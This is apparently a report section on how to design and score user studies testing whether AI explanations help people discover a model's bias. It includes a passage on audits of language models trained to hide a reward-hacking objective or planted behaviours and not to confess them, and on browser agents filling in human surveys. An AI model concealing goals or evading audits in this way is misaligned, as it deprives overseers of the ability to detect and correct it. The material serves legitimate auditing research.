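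If participants write their own hypotheses, some may name position because they saw it in the tutorial video. A tutorial on a different subject, such as a program that sorts letters into urgent and ordinary post, would avoid this. All groups in the main study should receive the same tutorial, and the designer should pilot it beforehand by comparing a group that receives it with one that doesn't. The tutorial works if more people find the planted bias and false alarms don't rise by as much.

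### Testing the information before recruiting people

Participants can understand a task and still fail because the explanations lack the information they need. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking for this with an algorithm before running the study. The researcher collects many examples of what a participant would see, each with the correct answer, and trains a machine-learning model on them. If this trained model can't answer new examples correctly, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information or presents it in a form that is very hard to use.

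One of their tests was close to bias discovery. The task was to say whether a model that predicts incomes had been trained on faulty data, in which the researchers had replaced some high earners' ages with the average age. They tested LIME, SHAP (another feature attribution method) and a GAM, a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and can be explained by showing the curves. They then gave the same task to 80 people, 20 for each kind of information, who practised on 15 examples with feedback and answered 15 more without it.

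| Information shown | Algorithm | People |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The four methods rank in the same order for the algorithm and for people, and both did clearly better with SHAP or the GAM than with the other two. But the percentages are very different. The algorithm never made a mistake with SHAP, while people were wrong a third of the time, so a perfect simulated score doesn't mean that participants will find the task easy.

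In another task, people and the algorithm had to say whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise its predicted price. With LIME, people scored at least 20 percentage points higher than with any alternative, and the algorithm at least 34 points higher. But small differences in the algorithm's scores did not predict differences in people's. The algorithm did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation (64.9% and 60.3%), whereas people did slightly worse (41.4% and 48.6%). Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look only at large, statistically significant differences.

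The method can also help researchers choose how much material to include and how strong to make a bias. On the income task, the algorithm's accuracy with SHAP was 63% when it was given one person's data at a time, 84% with ten people's and almost 100% with a hundred. When the researchers altered only 5% of the relevant ages, accuracy fell to 81% with SHAP and 59% with the GAM, even with a thousand people's data. Testing these variations on human participants would have been much more expensive.

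A designer could adapt this to Two4Two by training a few hundred classifiers, half of them with a colour bias, and generating explanations for each. The algorithm would learn to identify the biased classifiers from their explanations. This training would give it an advantage over the participants, who see only one classifier and get no feedback on their hypotheses.

The algorithm can also score well when the explanations are false. Suppose a defective method always highlights the background when the classifier uses colour. The algorithm would learn to associate a highlighted background with colour bias and score 100%, while people would blame the background. Chen and colleagues warn of this risk and recommend checking separately that the explanations are faithful to the model. A low score can also be misleading, since people are still better than algorithms at learning from some kinds of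 data.

Their pilots with people revealed problems that no simulation would have found. Participants struggled with the furniture task when each item had three or more features, so the researchers reduced the number to two. Other tasks can include more features. Two4Two participants judged five attributes, but they could consider them one at a time, whereas the furniture task required people to combine several numbers.

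The pilots also showed that participants can learn the wrong strategy from instructions. Chen and colleagues had told participants that a positive importance score meant a measurement contributed to a high price. Several participants took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price, which isn't always true, and followed this rule instead of learning from the feedback. The researchers replaced this description of the score with a shorter one. A designer can detect such problems by asking pilot participants how they reached their answers.

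### Answers written by chatbots

Written hypotheses are especially vulnerable to participants who use chatbots. A participant can take a screenshot of the explanations, ask a chatbot what the classifier relies on and paste in the reply. If the chatbot interprets the pictures correctly, the researchers will have measured its ability instead of the participant's. If it receives only the text of the question, it will probably list common biases, such as background, lighting and texture, and a scoring rule that ignores wrong guesses could count that list as correct. A bonus for correct answers gives participants another reason to use a chatbot.

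In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for chatbot use among 250 people who took a survey about drones and privacy in summer 2025. They flagged participants who copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted text at least once per open question, or who admitted using AI. In the basic five-minute version, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 19%. The researchers also could not confirm who had used a chatbot.

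On one question analysed in detail, the flagged answers had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others, and covered four themes instead of one. An answer that mentions four features is more likely to include the planted one by luck. Counting false alarms or asking for a single hypothesis offers some protection against this.

Estimates of how common it is for crowd workers to answer open questions with a language model vary widely. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they attributed to a language model. They also cite a finding from *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) that 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used such models for open questions.

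Other evidence is more reassuring. In a preprint covered by Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Gordon and colleagues flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a person, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded that study and has not released its detection tool to outside researchers, so they cannot check the result. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports higher figures from a preprint by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues. Verified humans failed tests for AI about 2% of the time, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk.

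Some of these studies look for people who paste in a chatbot's text, and others look for programs that complete a survey on their own. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, argue that some warnings about contaminated surveys confuse distinct risks. In a bias-discovery study, though, a person who pastes in a chatbot's hypothesis does as much damage as a program. Mechanical Turk is the worst place to recruit in every study that includes it, so a designer should avoid it.

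The usual quality checks don't reliably catch answers written by chatbots. Sixt and colleagues looked for answers that people had copied from one attribute to the next, but a chatbot can easily write a different answer for each. Of the 44 researchers who had seen suspicious answers, 28 took unusually fast completion as a sign. In Xu and Malkin's study, however, the flagged participants were slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although the difference was not significant. A comprehension question worked better than expected. Chatbots answered it correctly when the researchers tested them, but only 67.4% of the flagged participants did, compared with 90.9% of the others. Perhaps the flagged participants used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest.

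Blocking copy and paste has drawbacks. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of responses were of low quality, with one-word or irrelevant answers to open questions. They estimate at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a chatbot. On Prolific, AI use fell from 8% to zero after people were asked not to use it, though with groups of 50 this could be chance. The request is easy to add and may also stop some automated programs. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three browser agents, which can fill in web pages without help. Claude's agent refused all 30 times when the survey asked for human answers, Gemini's refused whatever the survey said, and Perplexity's completed seven of 30. People may well be using agents now that are more capable or less likely to refuse.

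A designer can ask participants not to use AI, ask again at the end whether they did, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay. The survey can also record when people paste text, as long as the consent form mentions it. The designer should decide in advance which of these records will flag an answer, and report the results with and without the flagged answers, as Velutharambath and colleagues recommend. The report should also give the number of flags in each group, because people who receive a confusing explanation may be more tempted to ask a chatbot for help, which could make that explanation look better than it is.

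### Language models in place of participants

A researcher might use chatbots as pilot participants. They can complete the whole questionnaire in minutes and help find contradictory instructions, broken links and questions that give away the answer. If a chatbot names the planted bias from the wording alone, without seeing any pictures, the designer should rewrite the question. The researcher can also use the chatbots' answers to test the scoring rubric and compare them with suspicious answers from real participants.

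Answers generated by a language model are a poor guide to how many participants will find the bias. Xu and Malkin found that answers flagged as chatbot-written were more similar to each other than the other answers were, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Those answers came from crowd workers using chatbots in unknown ways, so a researcher who asked a model to play many different people might get more variety. But 50 answers from one model are still not independent opinions, and a designer can't use their spread to predict how much real participants will differ.

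Language models may also perform too well to stand in for people in a pilot. When Gordon and colleagues had three chatbots take their survey, they scored higher than people on nearly all measures of response quality. A pilot should show where people get bored, misread a saliency map or dismiss a bias because of one exception. A model that reads every instruction carefully will not reveal these problems, and telling it to act tired produces only an imitation of a tired person. None of these studies tested simulated participants on bias discovery. Until someone compares them with people on the same planted biases, designers should use them to check materials, not to predict scores.

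### A pilot checklist

A pilot with 20 people per group is enough to find the most common problems. A problem that affects 15% of people has a 96% chance of affecting at least one of 20 participants. The limits below are rough suggestions, and the designer should choose final ones before looking at the pilot data.

| Check | Warning sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Sessions run well over half an hour, or the last answers are much shorter than the first | Show fewer pictures or ask about fewer features |
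| Comprehension | More than one in ten fail a test twice, or failures are concentrated in one group | Rewrite the tutorial, and ask those who failed what they thought it meant |
| All-or-nothing reasoning | People reject the planted bias because of a few exceptions | Add an example of a tendency and one of a chance imbalance |
| Floor effect | Almost nobody finds the bias in any group | Make the feature more visible, then measure the model's reliance on it again |
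| Ceiling effect | Almost everyone finds it from the outputs alone | Make the feature less visible or plant a different bias |
| Copied answers | Pasted text, repeated phrases or long lists of possible features | Ask for one hypothesis and the pictures that support it, or supervise a small group in person |

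## Making the study more realistic

Participants in the Two4Two study spent about half an hour on invented animals, after a video had told them about bias. People who use a biased model at work have real data and a job to do, and usually nobody has warned them about bias. To get closer to that situation, a designer can change four things: the participants, the data and model, the task, and whether participants are told that a bias exists.

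### Four kinds of realism

A designer can change each of these while keeping the other three fixed. Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels combine several of the changes, but making them one at a time lets the designer tell which one altered the result.

A designer could show the Two4Two pictures to machine-learning engineers, who inspect models for a living. The main drawback is a smaller sample, because specialists are expensive and hard to recruit. Two of the more reliable studies in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* illustrate the difference in size. One randomly assigned 118 non-experts to three kinds of explanation. The other had only 35 neurosurgeons, who each read 25 brain scans under three conditions. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. They completed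 the conditions in that order, so the last small gain could come from practice.

The designer could keep the lay participants and the questions but replace the animals with photographs and plant the bias in a classifier that people use in practice. The designer would then have less control over the study, because participants would bring domain knowledge that they couldn't apply to invented data, and the classifier may have other biases that are missing from the answer key.

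Participants could instead sort pictures of animals with the classifier's help, for a bonus, and say only afterwards how they think the classifier works. They would have to notice the bias while concentrating on something else, as real users do. However, fewer people would find it, and each person could give only one unprompted answer.

Finally, the designer could leave out the video about bias. Warnings can be more or less specific. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), AI auditors question a language model that has a hidden preference, such as one for owls or Fanta. The auditors know that they are looking for a preference, but not that it concerns animals or drinks. In a study with people, the designer could give no warning, say that the model may have a fault, say that the fault concerns a social group, or name race. People who know that there is a fault can write "it seems biased" without having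 found anything, so this answer should get no credit, as in *Distill to Detect*.

More realistic studies also take more of participants' time. Suppose a bias affects 5% of the cases a doctor sees, and people need about ten affected cases to notice a pattern. Participants would have to work through 200 cases, which would take almost seven hours at two minutes each. If the designer raises the share of affected cases to half, 20 cases and 40 minutes are enough, but participants then see the bias ten times as often as they would at work.

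### Clinicians with a biased diagnostic model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., JAMA, 2023) tested explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

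According to the trade publication The Hospitalist, the clinicians assessed the first two of nine patients without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

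The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The explanations were heatmaps laid over the X-rays, and this model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

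Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The predictions changed it by the following number of percentage points (95% intervals in brackets):

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have had no effect, slightly reduced accuracy, or recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model, but they clearly did not recover all of it.

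Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. The study measured diagnostic accuracy, so it did not directly measure whether they noticed. A clinician who ignored the heatmap could have given the same wrong answer as one who saw that it highlighted bones, distrusted the model, and was still unsure of the diagnosis.

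The clinicians also had little chance to work out what the model relied on. They saw three biased predictions and three standard ones, and their task was to diagnose patients. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% did not know AI models could be systematically biased, so most of them knew little about models despite their expertise in X-rays. Some participants in the "trust junk" study noticed a bias without being warned, but they were asked questions about fairness.

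A designer could keep Jabbour and colleagues' task and add an open question after the last patient, such as "Did you notice anything about how the AI reached its predictions?" The question comes too late to affect the diagnoses, and it would separate clinicians who missed the bias from those who saw it and followed the model anyway. The first group needs a clearer explanation, and the second may need advice on what to do with a faulty prediction.

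### Teams searching for a hidden objective

Clinicians have a few minutes per patient, but a company that audits its own model can give a team much longer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised an exercise that resembled such an audit. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, earning high scores in training in ways that the developers did not intend. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

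We can learn almost nothing about how often auditors would succeed from three successes in four teams, because the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from 19% to 99%. Adding more people to each team would not narrow the interval, because team members share their ideas and submit one answer. The teams also all investigated the same model with the same objective, so even a hundred teams would have given a success rate for that objective only.

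Researchers can still learn a lot about methods from a few teams. If each team keeps a log, researchers can see which lead it followed first, which tool output changed its mind, and how long it spent on leads that turned out to be wrong. Designers can use these observations to improve a tool or decide what a larger study should measure. A single success also shows that the task is possible.

Sheshadri and colleagues point out that these exercises need available auditors and that nobody can repeat one after learning the answer. Later researchers have therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents. *AuditBench* has 56 versions of a language model, with 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then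 used two methods to train the models not to confess.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second language model to write the openings of many texts, which the audited model then continued, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. The worst tool altered the model's internal activations to make it more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Models altered in this way often reported misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

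Some tools produced good evidence that agents failed to use. One hidden behaviour was growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries from an automated testing tool described this directly, but agents misread it as sycophancy. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had a similar difficulty with saliency maps.

With this many runs, researchers can compare tools precisely, but the success rates apply to one agent with ten guesses. A person might ignore a tool that the agent uses well, or understand one that the agent misreads. The rates also depend on which bias the researchers planted. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent look for the demographic biases in 163 of their medical models, and it found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. Altering the models' activations helped with racial bias but lowered the success rate for age bias by 21 percentage points.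 An exercise with human teams and a single planted bias could therefore find that the same tool helps or that it hurts, depending on the bias.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanation tools on behaviours that language models had acquired naturally. Their software, CHIVE, runs a model on real users' requests and flags surprising responses. It then edits the request in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, 26 of a model's 30 responses misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. Two of the code's inputs were named "max" and "min", although they did not work as a maximum and a minimum. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained the mistake.

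The researchers turned these experiments into statements of the form "this edit would change the behaviour". A statement counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. An AI agent read the original conversation and judged how likely each statement was to be true. Three tools that describe a model's internal activations did not improve the agent's judgments, even though the same kinds of tools had helped agents find planted behaviours.

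This suggests that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones, but the two tests differ in other ways. An agent looking for a planted behaviour has to discover something hidden. In the CHIVE test, the behaviour was visible in the conversation and the statement included a possible cause, so the tools had less to add. Researchers would have to use the same task for both planted and natural behaviours to find out whether a behaviour's origin matters.

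The method is useful for studies with people because it identifies the cause of a bias that nobody planted, which gives researchers something to check participants' answers against. An investigation costs about $1 to $2. A designer could choose natural behaviours with one strong, measured cause, show participants the model's responses with or without an explanation, and ask what triggers the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues removed cases with unstable or confusing causes, so a study using the remaining cases would still be simpler than real use.

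Another option is to plant a flaw in an otherwise realistic model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) did this with 32 models trained on real trial data. A language model that saw only the predictions found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, but it also reported many problems that a check on the model did not confirm. Human participants may also report problems that aren't there, but some of their unexpected answers will be correct, because a model trained on real data has irregularities that nobody planted. The designer should set aside time to test these answers and, as in that audit, set the rules for judging them before the study starts.

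### An explanation that announces the bias

A study can use a realistic decision without testing whether people can discover a model's bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without special expertise to grant or deny parole to people with criminal records. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and an explanation of the AI's ethnic bias. The order of the three conditions varied, and sessions took an hour on average.

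The criminal records came from COMPAS, a set of American court data in which ethnicity, sex and criminal history are linked. Daish and colleagues broke these links by copying each criminal history to a white man, a white woman, a Black man and a Black woman, and giving the copies new names, ages and photographs. All four groups had the same histories and reoffended equally often, so a participant who treated them differently could not be responding to a real difference in the data. This made the study better controlled but somewhat less realistic, since a real parole board would see the differences that the researchers removed.

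The study used no real AI. The researchers made half of the recommendations correct and generated the explanations randomly. Each explanation was a chart with a line marking how biased the AI was and against which group, and bars showing how much each feature contributed.

The chart stated the AI's bias, so participants did not have to infer it from the AI's behaviour. The study therefore tests whether people can read such a statement and whether they act on it. Even reading it was difficult, as participants identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, when guessing between two answers would score 50%. Daish and colleagues nevertheless call this a high degree of understanding. To test whether people can discover a bias using the same parole cases, a designer would need a model with one consistent bias, explanations of its individual recommendations,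 and a question at the end about what the model relied on.

Whether the charts changed people's decisions is also less certain than the title suggests. For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between Black and white candidates, ignoring its direction. The average gap was much smaller with explanations. But participants made more decisions in that condition, and a gap calculated from a few decisions is larger by chance. The last column shows the average gap for people who are right 60% of the time whatever the candidate's ethnicity:

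| Condition | Decisions per ethnic group | Reported gap (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| AI recommendation | 8 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| Recommendation and explanation | 16 | 11.1 | 13.7 |

Unbiased participants would have produced nearly the same decline. The gap between men and women also shrank, from 24.5 to 11.0 points, although the explanations concerned only ethnicity. Daish and colleagues had concluded from an earlier simulation that the unequal numbers would not matter significantly, but these figures suggest that they did. Giving participants the same number of decisions in every condition would have avoided the problem.

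### Whether results from lay people apply to experts

The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study knew what pneumonia looks like, but most did not know that models can be biased. The reverse is usually true of machine-learning engineers. A designer who asks whether results from lay participants apply to "experts" therefore has to say which kind of expertise matters.

Furby compared experts and lay people using models that first identify named properties and then derive an answer from them. Twelve participants with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. The model recognised properties such as "plaque" and "scale", and participants could edit these to see whether its diagnosis changed. The 104 lay participants each played 14 games of blackjack with advice from a similar model, which recognised properties of the cards.

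Dermatology experts agreed with the model slightly less often on images where they had experimented with the properties than on the others (78.1% against 81.8%), but lay players agreed with it more often on the images they had experimented with (86.7% against 77.1%). Furby suggests that the experts treated the model as a second opinion, while lay players followed it when they were unsure.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The experts experimented on only 32 images, so their difference amounts to about one image. Participants also chose when to experiment, so an expert may have done so because the diagnosis already looked wrong. In that case, the disagreement caused the experimenting, not the other way round. The two groups also differed in other ways, since one diagnosed skin conditions and the other played cards with a different model.

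To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to give experts and lay people the same task. They could show the same skin images, model and explanations to dermatologists and to lay people who had taken a short lesson on the relevant terms. If an explanation improved bias discovery by about the same amount in both groups, researchers would have some reason to use lay participants to test similar explanations. They could use Two4Two to test the effect of knowledge about models. Nobody has domain knowledge about Peekies and Stretchies, so a difference between engineers and lay people with a similar education would probably come from what they know about models.

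Until someone runs such a comparison, results from lay participants are most credible for difficulties that expertise doesn't remove, such as telling colour from shape in a highlighted region, and least credible when understanding an explanation depends on knowing the subject.

### The designs side by side

The number of observations in these studies is a poor guide to how much they reveal about bias discovery. The table counts each judgment, decision or investigation as one observation.

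| Study | Participants | Time or work each | Observations | Known answer | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixt and colleagues, main comparison | 192 lay people kept | About half an hour | 960 judgments of features | Measured reliance on each feature | Which display helps people identify features of invented animals |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | Nine patients, three judgments each | Up to 12,339 judgments | Correct diagnoses and a deliberate bias | Whether heatmaps protect diagnoses from a biased model |
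| Marks and colleagues | Four teams | One open investigation | 4 results | Planted objective | That auditors can find such an objective |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | One AI agent | Runs of 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text) | 896 runs per set of tools | Planted behaviours | Which tools help this agent |
| Daish and colleagues | 48 lay people | About an hour | 2,688 decisions | Whether candidates reoffended, but no real model | How people respond to a stated bias |
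| Furby, experts | 12 people with dermatology expertise | Ten images | 120 diagnoses | Correct diagnoses, no planted bias | How specialists use a model that they can adjust |
| Furby, lay people | 104 people | 14 games with AI | 1,456 games | Best move in each game | How lay people use such a model |

Jabbour and colleagues collected the most observations, but in none of them does a clinician name the bias. Marks and colleagues collected only four, each a team's attempt to discover something that nobody had described to it. No study in the table combines experts, ordinary work, no warning and a scored hypothesis about the model.

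### Dividing a fixed budget

Most researchers can't afford a large, realistic study of every available explanation. A cheaper plan is to test all of the explanations in a simple study with lay people, drop the weak ones, and test the rest with experts under realistic conditions.

Suppose a designer has £20,000 and six explanations to test. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing another explanation with the sorted grid would cost £1,400, which is about £9 per person assuming two groups of 80. At that rate, a first study of all six explanations and a baseline would need 560 people and cost about £5,000. If an expert costs £250, including recruitment, the remaining £15,000 would pay for a second study with 60 experts. If the first study narrowed the six explanations to two, the designer could split the experts into three groups of 20, one of which sees only the model's outputs. Without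 the first study, the whole budget would pay for 80 experts, or about 11 for each of seven groups.

Twenty experts per group is still a small sample. If 10 of 20 found the bias from the outputs and 14 of 20 found it with an explanation, the difference could easily be due to chance. The designer should use the expert study to learn how people work as well as how many succeed. Experts could use the model on their own kind of data for an hour or two, without a warning about bias, while the researchers record when they look at the explanation and what they conclude from it. An interview afterwards can show why they missed something.

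The first study should eliminate only explanations that clearly don't help. It would eliminate Sixt and colleagues' concept-based explanations, which did far worse than the grid, but keep their counterfactuals because they helped people notice colour.

A ranking from an easy test may not hold in a harder one. In *AuditBench*, the tool that had another model write text openings succeeded in up to 87% of runs on models trained on documents. On the hardest models to audit, which were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat the chat interface by more than about two percentage points. The first study should therefore include at least two models with biases planted in different ways, and should keep any explanation that helps with at least one of them.

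Starting with lay people also has a drawback, because an explanation useful only to experts would never reach the second study. People can learn something about a pneumonia model from a heatmap over the collarbones only if they know that those bones are irrelevant. The word "plaque" helps a dermatologist more than someone who associates it with teeth. If lay people failed with these explanations, the designer would learn little about how useful the explanations are in a hospital.

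This objection is valid for explanations that depend on specialist knowledge, since a tutorial can't give lay participants a radiologist's training. The designer can reserve a place in the expert study for one such explanation, however it performs in the first study. With 60 experts, adding this fourth group reduces each group from 20 people to 15. The designer should choose the explanation and write down what knowledge it requires before seeing any results. Otherwise, the developer of any method that failed could say that it was meant for experts.

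## Scoring the answers and choosing the sample size

Three of the five features in the Two4Two study were relevant, so a participant who called all five relevant without looking at the pictures would have scored 60%, and one who called all five irrelevant would have scored 40%. Neither would know anything about the classifier, so the 20-point gap reflects only which answer they preferred. An explanation that makes people more likely to answer "relevant" can raise their scores in the same way.

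### Sensitivity and response tendency

Psychologists first used signal detection theory to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone. In bias discovery, the theory assumes that people see some amount of evidence that the model uses a feature and say "relevant" when the evidence exceeds a personal threshold. A good explanation makes the evidence stronger for relevant features than for irrelevant ones, but another explanation might only lower the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that percentage correct mixes these two effects.

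Separating them takes two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of relevant features that people call relevant, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of irrelevant features that they call relevant. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), is the average evidence for relevant features minus the average for irrelevant ones, in standard deviations. It is 0 for people who can't tell them apart and negative for people who tend to get them the wrong way round. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold. It is negative for people who lean towards answering "relevant" and positive for people who lean towards "irrelevant".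 Psychologists usually call this leaning "response bias", but "response tendency" avoids confusion with the model's bias.

Suppose one group has 84% hits and 50% false alarms, and another has 50% hits and 16% false alarms. Both have a *d′* of about 1, so they are equally good at telling relevant features from irrelevant ones. But if there are three relevant features and two irrelevant ones, the first group scores 70% correct and the second 64%.

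### The 240-person study rescored

Sixt and colleagues reported the percentages of correct answers. The table below was calculated for this report from their published averages. It pools legs, colour and shape into one hit rate, and background and posture into one false-alarm rate.

| Group | Correct | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 90.9% | 25.0% | 2.0 | −0.33 |
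| Sorted grid | 80.8% | 79.4% | 16.9% | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 36.7% | 74.6% | −1.0 | −0.16 |

Sensitivity was slightly higher with counterfactuals than with the grid, as was percentage correct. If all the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference of 0.23 in sensitivity would run from about −0.24 to 0.70, so the data don't settle which display is better. The difference in criterion is clearer, at 0.40 with an interval from 0.16 to 0.63. People who saw counterfactuals were generally more willing to call features relevant, which helps explain why they did better on colour and worse on the background.

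The concept group's result can't be due to guessing, because people who guess have a *d′* near 0 however often they say "relevant". This group said "relevant" twice as often for irrelevant features as for relevant ones, so the concepts systematically misled them.

The label "irrelevant" is doubtful for posture, which did affect the classifier's output. Without posture, the false-alarm rates are 21.0% for counterfactuals and 4.2% for the grid. The ranking by sensitivity then reverses, with a *d′* of 2.1 for counterfactuals and 2.5 for the grid. The difference in criterion grows, so the finding that counterfactuals made people readier to say "relevant" holds whether or not posture is labelled irrelevant.

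Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only for people with similar sensitivity and response tendencies. An alternative is to calculate *d′* for each participant, but with so few features most people will have a hit or false-alarm rate of 0 or 1, for which *z* is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of features of each kind. A participant who answers perfectly then has a hit rate of 3.5/4 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5/3, for a *d′* of 2.1. Someone who calls everything relevant gets 0.18 instead of 0, because the correction changes the two rates by different amounts. It is better to analyse everyone's answers together in a statistical model that allows people to differ.

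Percentage correct can agree closely with sensitivity. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a preprint, reanalyses 14 experiments in which 2,349 people judged whether others were lying, and finds that the two measures were almost perfectly correlated. The three Two4Two groups also come in the same order on both measures, but percentage correct doesn't show the change in response tendency.

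Signal detection works best when hits and false alarms concern the same feature. In the invented example, four groups judged models with and without a colour bias. Of the people who saw only outputs, 50% called colour relevant when it was and 15% when it wasn't, which gives a *d′* of 1.04. With the explanation, the rates were 75% and 40%, which gives a *d′* of 0.93. Sensitivity did not improve, and the criterion fell from 0.52 to −0.21. Every answer is about colour, so differences in visibility between features can't affect the comparison.

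### How many people a comparison needs

A study's power is the probability that it will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% significance level. To compare two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the significance level and the power.

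In the Two4Two study, 59% of the grid group and 82% of the counterfactual group identified the colour bias. Detecting a difference of that size takes

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.59 \times 0.41 + 0.82 \times 0.18}{0.23^2} \approx 58$$

people per group. The overall scores of 80.8% and 84.5% are much closer together. The same formula gives about 1,640 answers per group, or 330 people who answer five questions each.

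The figure of 330 assumes that a person's five answers are independent. If the correlation between them is *ρ*, the designer has to multiply the sample by 1 + 4*ρ*. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the sample to about 460 per group.

The figure of 58 is also optimistic. The difference on colour attracted attention because it was large, so some of its size may be luck. If the true rates were 59% and 74%, each group would need 152 people. A designer should therefore plan for the smallest difference that would make the explanation worth using, rather than the one an earlier study found.

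Peters and colleagues surveyed 220 user studies of explanations from 2012 to 2022 and found that most did not justify their sample sizes, according to *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024). *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 128 papers that tested their claims on people, 13 of which did not report the number of participants. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants for user studies at leading venues such as the human-computer interaction conference CHI. A study that split 20 participants into two groups of ten would detect the colour difference only about one time in five.

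Recent studies are often larger. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calculated that it needed 53 people in each of six conditions, recruited 320 and kept 316. The calculation used a "medium" effect, a conventional value that doesn't depend on the task. With two groups and a standard deviation of 20 points, a medium effect would be a difference of 10 points, or half a question out of five. A designer who wants to detect smaller improvements needs more people.

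### When a difference is not significant

The Two4Two study compared counterfactuals with the grid in groups of 62 and 71 people. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, a study of that size would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 3.7 points. It could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so its non-significant result is not evidence that the two methods work equally well.

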